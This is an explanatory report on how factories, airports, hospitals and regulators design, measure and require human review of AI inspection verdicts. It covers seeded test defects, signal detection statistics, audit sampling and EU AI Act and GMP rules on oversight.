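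Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Participants then sketched screens they would rather use. The researchers used these sketches and a theory of job design to develop twelve design considerations, on topics such as variety, feedback, workload and contact with colleagues.

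The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed at a 2025 research seminar distinguishes people who correct single outputs, people who watch for trends and retrain the model, and people who enforce the rules. It includes a template in which an organization writes down each person's tasks, powers and limits. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, which is also a risk in double reading. They tested whether the template was practical, but not whether organizations that use it catch more errors.

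| Recommendation | Proposed by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sort items by certainty or consequences | Faas and colleagues | Screening trials tested similar sorting |
| Remove the accept button for single items | Faas and colleagues | Proposal only |
| Remind people to take breaks or finish | Faas and colleagues | Attention declines, but the reminders are untested |
| Train overseers for the task | Gaube and colleagues | General AI training did not prevent errors in one trial |
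| Let overseers halt the system | Gaube and colleagues | Supported by argument and accident reports |

The workshop participants removed the accept button because it drew them back into grading everything. Removing it could do harm in inspection, because reviewers who don't have to respond to each part can let parts pass without looking at them. Deciding first also requires the task that participants found so tedious, judging the item and then comparing the result with the AI's.

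### Does the line have time for this?

Every added step takes time, and people tend to avoid steps they dislike. Participants rated the forcing steps in Buçinca's experiment as more complex, and the veterinary radiologists who decided first found the AI less useful. A busy reviewer can get around the step by pressing accept on every image just to see the verdict. The German alert has the same weakness, because someone who marks every examination as unsuspicious will still be alerted to the most suspicious ones. On a fast line, the procedure might then add work without producing a second judgment.

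This is a convincing argument against applying the steps to every part. An extra 5 seconds per part adds up to 139 hours for 100,000 parts, but less than 7 hours for the roughly 4,850 parts in the middle band. Reviewers may also mind the steps less on those parts, since the workshop participants found ambiguous and unusual cases more engaging than routine ones. To discourage reviewers from clicking an answer without inspecting the part, the factory can record first answers separately from final ones and check them with seeded defects.

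But selecting parts for review by score leaves out defective parts that the system passed with high confidence, so some checks have to be chosen another way, for example by time or by tool.

### A plan for 100,000 parts

At 2,400 parts an hour, 100,000 parts take about 42 hours to inspect, or just over five eight-hour shifts. The plan uses the earlier model and the two edges of the middle band. A first look takes 15 seconds, seeing the verdict and confirming the answer takes another 5, and checking a clearly acceptable part takes 10.

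| Parts | Number (defective) | Procedure | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear defects | 613 (400) | Automatic rejection | 0 |
| Doubtful flags | 1,852 (75) | Decide from an unmarked image beside a reference, then see the verdict. A second person must independently agree before release | 19.8 |
| Doubtful passes | 3,000 (15) | The same first look by one person, with no verdict afterwards | 12.5 |
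| Clear passes | 94,535 (10) | Check 1,000 parts, in blocks of 100 around tool changes | 2.8 |
| Reserve | – | Recheck one held batch of 1,000 parts | 2.8 |

Review takes about 38 hours in total, or a little over 7 hours per shift. Three trained people who alternate half an hour of review with half an hour of other work can review for a combined 12 hours per shift, which leaves time for handovers and busy periods. Doubtful flags and doubtful passes arrive in the same queue, so reviewers can't tell from the queue what the model decided.

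Suppose each reader catches 70% of the defects in the middle band and wrongly rejects 5% of the good parts, and the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.3. Both readers then miss about 15% of the defective parts in that band. About 26 defective parts escape in total, compared with 37 when one person reviews the middle band and 25 when the factory rejects every flag without review. But the plan scraps only about 550 good parts, while automatic rejection scraps 1,990. At the earlier wage of €0.10 per 10 seconds, the review time costs about €1 for each good part saved.

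The result depends heavily on the 70%. If readers catch only half of the defects in the middle band, about 42 escape.

If a defect is dangerous, the factory should reject all flagged parts without reviewing the doubtful ones. If one person still checks the 3,000 doubtful passes and catches 70% of the defects among them, escapes fall to about 15 and total review time falls to 18 hours, but the factory scraps about 2,160 good parts.

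The blocks around tool changes are meant to catch a worn tool whose cracked parts all score as clearly acceptable. If 20 of an afternoon's 1,000 parts are cracked and reviewers spot half of the cracks they look at, a random 1% sample of all clear passes has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Checking 100 parts from that afternoon raises the chance to 64%. A reviewer who finds one crack can hold the batch and use the reserve.

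## How can an operator find out whether its reviewers catch errors?

The plan for 100,000 parts depends heavily on the assumption that each reviewer catches 70% of the defects in the middle band. Ordinary production records would not show the true figure. To measure it, an operator has to give reviewers items whose condition it already knows, or have someone recheck a sample of their work.

### Why override rates and complaints mislead

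The override rate is the share of the model's verdicts that reviewers change. A low rate can mean either that the model is very good or that the reviewer agrees with everything. Managers may still be tempted to put the rate on a dashboard because software can count it automatically.

In the example factory, the model passes 97,535 parts, 25 of them defective. If a reviewer checks every passed part, catches 80% of the defects and never rejects a good part, they will overrule the model about once in every 4,900 parts. At 10 seconds per part, they check 2,880 parts in an eight-hour shift and have a 55% chance of finishing it without overruling the model. An operator therefore can't tell from one shift without overrides whether the reviewer checked the parts or accepted them all without looking.

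High override rates are just as hard to interpret. A reviewer who upholds 90% of the correct flags and overrules 95% of the false alarms would overrule 79% of the 2,465 flags and ship 48 defective parts. Another reviewer who overruled 79% of the flags at random would have the same override rate but ship about 370 defective parts.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and counting escapes comes closer to measuring that than counting overrides does. But many escapes are discovered months later, and some never are. A customer may not bother to report a scratch, and a cracked part may fail only after the warranty has ended. The latest month's count is therefore almost always too low. The count may also fall simply because the factory made fewer defective parts.

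*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in their own research and development track a random sample of its outputs. For each output, they would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. A factory could store similar information under each part's serial number, then look up the model's score and the reviewer's answer when a complaint arrived.

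### Sensitivity and criterion

If an operator knows which items are defective, it can calculate two rates for each reviewer. The hit rate H is the share of defective items the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate F is the share of good items the reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory, the source of the bell-curve model used earlier, turns these rates into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

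c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 95% becomes 1.64. Shares below 50% become negative, so 15% becomes −1.04. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells defective items from good ones, and a value of 0 is no better than guessing. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before rejecting an item. It is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to reject and negative for those who reject readily.

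Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 defective parts and 100 good ones. The last two rows of the table apply each reviewer's rates to the example factory's 475 correct flags and 1,990 false ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts rejected | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Good parts rejected | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Accuracy in the test | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.07 |
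| Criterion (c) | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Defective parts cleared | about 24 | about 71 | about 71 |
| Good parts scrapped | about 300 | about 100 | about 300 |

A and B are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but B would ship three times as many defective parts. B and C differ in the same way as the two tiring reviewers in the earlier example. B only needs to be told to reject parts more readily, while C needs training, better images or more time.

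The formula for d′ assumes that the bell curves for good and defective items are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues found that the widths differ for baggage X-rays. When they told screeners to pass a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless, 21 of the 31 screeners became stricter. These 21 caught 90% of the threats they knew from training, up from 79%, but also stopped 25% of harmless bags, up from 9%. Their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which made them look worse at the job, but their eye movements showed no sign of a poorer search.

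A likely reason is that some threats are much harder to recognize than others, which makes the curve for dangerous bags wider. A variant of d′ allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the curve for good items divided by the width of the curve for defective ones. With s set at 0.6, the screeners' scores barely changed (2.03 before and 2.08 after). Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′. A factory that sees d′ fall after telling its reviewers to be stricter should check d_a before sending them for training.

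### How airports test screeners with false threats

Airports can't judge screeners by the bombs they find, because real bombs are too rare. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored pictures of threats to the X-ray images that screeners see during normal work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how it works:

1. The screener logs in with a personal identifier, so that the system can record each person's results separately.
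2. The system merges a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, into the image of a real bag. The position varies, and nothing on the screen gives the test away.
3. The screener decides about the bag in the usual way.
4. A message tells the screener whether they caught or missed the false threat, which stays visible until they clear the message. If they stopped a bag that contained no false threat, a message appears too, so they know that their suspicion concerns something real.
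5. The system keeps each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Another version shows a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. It works only where screeners cannot see the real bags, and a screener should not see the same image again within a year. Some airports also use software that clears simple bags without human review. The regulation forbids this software from clearing test images, because otherwise some would never reach a screener.

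At many airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low have to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job. The US also sets a monthly target but keeps the figure secret, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Measuring hit rates is useful only if somebody collects and studies the results. GAO found that some airports had not reported their screener test data from Threat Image Projection between 2009 and 2014, and that officials did not systematically look for national trends. It recommended that airports submit complete results to the national database.

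Screeners can recognize some of the false threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 8% of the images of threats in bags as unrealistic, compared with 65% of those of threats among loose items in a tray.

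Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the false threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. If they caught every unrealistic threat, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Familiarity with the threats may inflate the figure further. The screeners in Sterchi's experiment, before they became stricter, caught 79% of the threats they knew from training but only 58% of new ones. TIP is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on it also tend to do well in certification tests.

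### Do false threats improve detection?

Making targets more common could also counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, the students also found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In an experiment with eye tracking, their detection rate rose from 68% to 76%, and false alarms stayed rare.

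The benefit depended on what the extra displays contained. When students searched for both T and O but only one of the letters appeared in the extra displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often, which may explain why. A factory that seeds only scratches may therefore not help its reviewers detect cracks. Telling students the right answer after each extra display seemed to help them find the target that appeared there less often, but it was not essential.

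The paper also cites research that found higher detection rates at airports with TIP than at airports without it. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because US performance data are restricted.

Chen and Howe (2016) got a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could replace the first two if the time saved went into catch trials, extra images that always contain a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew about the catch trials and learned whether they had answered them correctly.

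In the more realistic of two experiments, the targets were fuzzy disks that resembled tumors. People found more of them with catch trials than with double reading, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. The other experiment, which used letters, produced weak evidence of a better d′ with catch trials. Chen and Howe concluded that catch trials were not worth testing in a clinical trial.

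These results conflict less than they seem to. The study with extra displays compared them with no extra displays, while Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second reader, who already catches some of the first reader's misses. The studies also used different targets. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so people who become more willing to report a target make few extra false alarms. A fuzzy disk on a noisy background is hard to identify even after looking, so people who become more willing to report one also report many harmless spots. Missing screws are more like the letters, and faint marks on brushed metal are more like the disks.

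An operator that wants to measure reviewers' ordinary performance should keep seeded defects rare, so that the test doesn't change that performance. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the daily work of 14 consenting radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case.

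The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six in the laboratory. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a special test session can make reviewers look much better than they are at work. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks.

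### Seeding the model's mistakes

A factory that uses an inspection model has to decide what verdict to show with each seeded defect. If the model flags the defect, the test measures whether the reviewer upholds a correct flag (h_flag). To measure whether the reviewer catches defects the model misses (h_pass), the factory must seed defects that the model passes.

The best test cases are defective parts that the model passed and that audits or complaints later identified. The factory can also run pictures of other known defects through the model and keep those it passes. Changing the on-screen verdict for an obvious dent to "pass" is easier, but it would overstate how many errors reviewers catch because real misses tend to be harder to see. If the factory has too few real misses, it can use altered verdicts as well and report those results separately.

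A defective part seeded to test the reviewer should appear exactly as a real miss would, with the model's own score and no highlight unless the system shows one on passed parts. After the reviewer answers, a message identifies the part as seeded and shows the defect. The factory should also seed some good parts, both flagged and passed, to measure false rejections. Without them, a reviewer who rejects almost everything would get an excellent result.

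Seeding three misses per shift gives a reviewer 60 in 20 shifts. For a reviewer who sees 2,880 passed parts per shift, this raises the frequency of defects from one in 3,900 to about one in 770, still well below the 1% at the hospital. But real defects are so rare in a factory that even a few seeds multiply their frequency, so the test may still slightly overstate the reviewer's usual catch rate.

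Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well experts notice planted AI errors, though the task was rating teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

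The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where a catch meant clearly disagreeing with the AI's score. They also wrongly disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. These rates correspond to a d′ (sensitivity) of about 1.1 and a c (response bias) of about 0.7, so the experts were reluctant to object, although this depends partly on how much disagreement the researchers counted as a catch. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. An operator that measures only a single detection rate for seeded defects can likewise overlook that its reviewers catch large dents but miss small cracks.

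Dong and colleagues planted 34 errors but had to discard eight, in some cases because the experts disagreed on the right score. Before a factory uses a seeded defect, it should have two or three experienced inspectors confirm that the part is defective and that the defect is visible in the image.

### Artificial images, lost trust and stray parts

A scratch pasted into a photograph may have the wrong edges or reflect light from the wrong direction. Reviewers can then learn to recognize the pasting and stop looking for scratches. Unaltered photographs of real defective parts avoid most of this problem if they come from the current product, camera and lighting. Airports can use a shared library of pictures. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the one approved for UK screening equipment. A factory usually has to build its own library and keep adding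 to it, because reviewers will remember a distinctive part.

Secret tests can also make reviewers feel spied on. The factory should probably tell them beforehand that seeded parts will appear and how it will use the results, but not when the parts will appear. If a single miss costs someone a bonus, their safest response is to reject every doubtful part, which raises the hit rate but also scraps more good parts. Feedback can also make the job better. Screeners have reported that TIP makes their work more engaging, and without feedback, a reviewer who only sees good parts can't know how well they are doing.

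Seeding can itself let a defective part through. If the screen shows a stored photograph instead of one of the part on the line, nobody has reviewed that part, so the system must show its image next. The hospital's researchers had a similar problem and kept the inserted cases out of official reports.

Physical seeds are riskier but test more. Putting a real cracked housing on the belt checks the camera, the model and the reviewer together, and if reviewers normally pick up the part, it is the only realistic test. The undercover tests at airports are similar, and they need checking too. A later GAO report, also titled *Aviation Security*, notes that the US screening agency found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

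If reviewers miss 6 of 60 physical seeds, six parts that the factory knows are defective are on their way to customers. The factory should therefore give every seed a hidden mark and a serial number that the shipping system rejects, and hold the batch until staff have recovered all the seeds.

### How many seeded defects are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 54 of 60 seeded defects. The observed detection rate p is 90%, but another 60 defects could easily give a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

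[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of seeded defects and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 54 defects caught out of 60, the range is about 80% to 95%.

| Seeded defects | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% |
| 240 | 216 | 86% to 93% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted defects. If a factory divides 60 of them among six reviewers, it can estimate the group's catch rate but learns very little about each person's. At the hospital, each radiologist saw only about seven of the inserted cases. Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the group catches 54 of 60 in one quarter and 48 of 60 in the next, the drop is not statistically significant.

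The factory needs a more precise estimate of how often reviewers uphold correct flags than of how often they catch the model's misses. If reviewers uphold 54 of 60 correct flags, they may be clearing from 22 to 95 of the 475 defective parts that the model flags. If they catch 54 of 60 seeded misses, between 1 and 5 of the model's 25 misses still get through. A factory whose reviewers see both kinds of part should therefore put most of its seeds among the flags. This assumes the model misses only about 25 parts, which seeding cannot establish.

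### Auditing the parts that the model passed

To estimate how many defects the model misses, someone has to examine a random sample of the parts it passed. In the example, an auditor has to examine about 3,900 passed parts, on average, to find one miss. At 10 seconds each, that takes almost 11 hours. An auditor who examines that many parts still has a 37% chance of finding no misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor has to examine about 11,700 parts.

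If an auditor finds no defects in n parts, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,900 parts with no defects, there could still be about 75 missed defects among the 97,535 parts, three times the actual number. The factory could then claim only that its model detects at least 86% of defects, although the true figure is 95%.

An audit is also a slow way to study reviewers. To see how they handle 60 real misses, an auditor would have to examine about 234,000 passed parts, which would take about 650 hours. Seeding provides 60 test cases in a month. The factory still needs audits to learn how often the model misses defects and what the missed defects look like, and it needs seeding to estimate how many of those misses reviewers catch.

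The auditor can save time by sampling some groups of parts more heavily. In the earlier plan, the 3,000 doubtful passes contain 15 defective parts, or one in 200, while the 94,535 clear passes contain 10, or about one in 9,450. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 doubtful passes and finds 5 defective parts. The estimate for that group is then 15. If the auditor also checks 3,000 clear passes and finds no defective parts, the clear passes could still contain up to about 94. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the clear passes, so the auditor can't skip them.

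These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every defect. An auditor who catches 80% of defects must check about 4,900 parts to find one that the reviewer missed. The auditor should examine the part itself instead of the photograph, before seeing the model's verdict, to avoid repeating the reviewer's mistakes. Including a few parts with known defects in the audit sample will show how often the auditor misses defects.

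## What do regulators require of human review?

European Union law will require effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but most factory inspection will probably fall outside that category. The law also sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Draft EU rules for medicine factories would go further by requiring some manufacturers to monitor the reviewer's performance.

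### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A factory that trains an inspection model for its own line can be both.

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. For a reviewer at an inspection screen, that means being able to:

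- understand what the model can and can't do, and notice when it starts to behave oddly
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems (the Act calls this automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly, including any score or highlight
- disregard or reverse a verdict
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these abilities into the system, tell the deployer what to arrange, or both. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, so it does not require double reading in inspection.

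The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has to ask a production manager before holding a batch probably lacks the necessary authority.

Neither article sets a detection rate, a minimum time per image or a maximum session length, and neither requires a test with known defects.

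### When does an inspection system count as high-risk?

The most likely way for an inspection system to count as high-risk is as a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must assess. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The regulation's introduction excludes "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations", so a model that looks for scratches on range hoods is not high-risk.

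A model that checks brake parts for cracks is harder to classify. A missed crack could kill someone, so the check is hard to call non-safety quality control. But the model is part of the inspection station, not the brake, so it may not be a safety component of the brake. The classification could also depend on how the provider describes the system, because the Commission's draft guidelines give intended purpose "an important role" in classification, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

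The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate list, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, this saves manufacturers from assessing the same component under both laws. However, the provisions the Commission must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a machine builder might have to make oversight possible while the AI rules leave the factory free to assign an untrained reviewer. Ordinary workplace-safety law would still apply.

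| System | Likely position under EU rules |
|---|---|
| Camera that looks for scratches on range hoods | Not high-risk |
| Model that checks brake parts for cracks | Unclear, possibly not high-risk |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes close | Machinery rules, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Software that flags explosives in baggage | Aviation-security rules, which are due to adopt similar requirements |
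| Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms | High-risk if an outside body has to assess it as a medical device |
| Camera that checks medicine vials for particles | Medicines manufacturing rules |

The Act's general starting date had been August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by field, such as education, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components and regulated products. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

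A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Factories often retrain inspection models, so these systems could lose the exemption if regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

One duty does apply to the scratch camera. Every provider and deployer must support its staff in learning about AI, whatever the risk level. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, companies had to ensure that staff knew enough.

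### How would anyone prove that the bias has been reduced?

Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). They point out that it requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. They reject reading this as merely a duty to put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Chavaillaz's study supports them, since a warning did not help the students in it detect more weapons.

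The clause also addresses only the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer can also cause the bias through its control of workload, training and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should make deployers share the duty, because people can hardly have the necessary competence if nobody has prepared them for a danger that the Act names.

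Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision can't establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. Reconstructing the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. An investigator also has to know what the right decision was. In hiring, for instance, a provider and a deployer may disagree about what counts as fair. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training material and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps are weak evidence on their own, since people whose minds wander can take longer over an image. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also argues that traditional compliance tests, which may include checklists, cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

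Human review is easier to test in inspection than in hiring because someone can usually cut open or measure a part to find out whether it is defective. Suppose a factory shows its reviewers 60 defects with a false "pass" from the model and 60 similar ones with no verdict. If they catch 33 of the first set and 48 of the second, the false verdict has lowered their detection rate by 25 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

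Proving an improvement takes more work. To show that training had cut the gap from 25 points to 10, the factory would need four tests, with and without the verdict, before and after the training, each with about 130 defects. A large manufacturer could supply the more than 500 defective parts required, but a small one may not have that many.

Another weakness of the clause for inspection is that it mentions only over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if that allows some human error. They warn that providers might respond by encouraging people to overrule the system too often. When people review only flagged parts, they let a defect through by wrongly overruling a flag. Article 14's general aim of minimizing risk should cover this error too, but a supplier that concentrates on over-reliance would be warning reviewers about the wrong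 bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. This seems practical, and the delay to the standards leaves time for it. An inspector using the checklist could still establish only whether a factory had taken sensible precautions.

### The draft rules for medicine factories

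Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of standards that medicine factories must meet. A new annex to the EU's GMP guidelines would cover AI. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international organization of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. A manufacturer therefore could not use a vial-inspection model that kept learning from reviewers' corrections during production.

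A model must be required to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well its human inspectors performed. The Silverline project would have failed this requirement, because it did not report the detection rate of the original station.

The test images have to cover common and rare variations, with enough examples in each subgroup, such as each type of defect. If human inspectors catch 80% of defective vials, a model that catches 54 of 60 test defects barely qualifies, because its true detection rate could be as low as 80%. To get the same assurance for each of eight kinds of defect, the manufacturer needs 480 defective vials. The draft discourages using artificially generated images to reach that number.

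During testing, the system should also record which features led to each decision, using heatmaps where suitable. Someone has to review these features before approving the results. This review could reveal misplaced highlights before they mislead anyone on the line.

The draft's rules on confidence scores are looser. The system should log the model's score for each prediction during testing, but the draft does not explicitly require this in production. If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model report "undecided" instead of giving a verdict. The manufacturer does not have to adopt this option, which would not help with a cracked vial that the model confidently passes. The draft protects better against such errors by requiring the manufacturer to monitor the model's performance regularly and check whether new images still resemble those it was tested for. It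 gives a change in lighting as an example of what this monitoring should detect.

The most important clause for reviewers applies when a person decides with the model's help and the manufacturer has done less testing of the model. The manufacturer then has to describe the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". For critical processes, the operator may have to review every output. The monitoring could resemble existing GMP rules for sterile medicines, which require people who inspect vials by eye to requalify at least once a year on sample defects, under realistic conditions that take account of fatigue and line speed.

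In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the clause as a trade in which the manufacturer may test the model less but must treat the reviewer as a monitored part of the process. He considers monitoring the reviewer harder, because companies have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

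A manufacturer that tests its model fully seems to have no duty under this clause to monitor the reviewer, even though a reviewer can dismiss correct flags from an excellent model.

Monitoring decisions one at a time can also miss patterns across them. One of Bhandari's clients used AI to rate the seriousness of production problems, and its quality team approved every rating because each looked plausible on its own. The team noticed that one site never received a "high" rating only when they compared several months of results. The model's training data came from a factory that made sterile products. This site did packaging, and the model gave low or medium ratings to reports that lacked the words in that data. A factory might also find a worn tool by comparing results across tools, even if no single image looks suspicious.

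The annex was still a draft on November 4, 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but the content could still change considerably. Experts at EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (June 30 and July 1, 2026) considered whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in medicine production and how much human oversight such systems would still need.

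### What does an effective overseer need?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why oversight fails. The paper concerns decisions about people and is not a legal interpretation, but several of the mistaken assumptions it lists also apply to inspection. One is that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, but a model that scores a cracked part as 97% acceptable will not. Another is that operators are free to disagree, but they may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

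A third mistaken assumption is that a decision stops being automated once a person has to approve it. EDPS says an organization should treat a system as if it were deciding alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. For the example factory, this would mean asking whether it could accept the model's 25 missed defects if the reviewer caught none of them. EDPS also recommends showing operators confidence scores, but the evidence for that is weaker, since people in Jain's fact-checking experiment over-relied on wrong verdicts even when the screen showed low confidence.

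*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The table applies them to inspection and compares them with the AI Act.

| Condition | At an inspection desk | In Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The reviewer can reject a part, hold a batch or stop the line | Override, stop function and authority |
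| Access to knowledge | The image shows the defect, and the reviewer knows what the model tends to miss | Understanding the system and interpreting its output |
| Self-control | The reviewer is alert enough to act on what they know | Awareness of automation bias, and unspecified "support" |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to find defects and loses nothing by reporting them | No explicit provision |

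The Act is much more specific about the first two conditions than the last two, which depend mainly on the deployer's shifts, staffing and bonuses. For example, a supplier can deliver a screen with every function that Article 14 requires, but the factory may still pay its reviewers by the number of parts shipped, which discourages them from rejecting parts.

A reviewer has to meet all four conditions at once. The analyst on duty before the East Palestine derailment could contact train crews, but that didn't help while the alert went unseen. Even a reviewer who meets all four may miss a rare crack, so the conditions are more useful for arranging the job than for showing that the review works.

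### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can then make things worse, because a reviewer's presence makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets the organizations that built and chose the system blame the reviewer when it fails.

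This could easily happen when a factory buys an inspection model. Suppose it can choose between a model that catches 95% of defects and a cheaper one that catches 80%, and it automatically rejects every flagged part. Of 500 defects, the better model misses 25 and the cheaper one misses 100. The factory buys the cheaper model and adds a reviewer to check the passed parts, assuming that this person will catch 80% of the misses. Under that assumption only 20 defects escape, so the cheaper model with a reviewer looks safer than the better model, which lets 25 through. If the reviewer actually catches 30%, 70 defects escape.

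Green's claim about what people can do is too broad to apply to inspection. Airport screeners improved a lot on the detector's results when the bombs were easier to recognize, and the late alert helped German radiologists find cancers. Inspectors' errors are also easier to measure than errors in the government decisions Green was writing about, where people often disagree about the right answer and feedback may take years.

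The AI Act also requires oversight to be effective, so a company can't comply just by putting someone in front of a screen. This requirement answers Green's objection only to the extent that it is enforced, and Laux and Ruschemeier's account of how hard it is to prove a violation strengthens the objection. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, shares the concern. He told the IAPP for its article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

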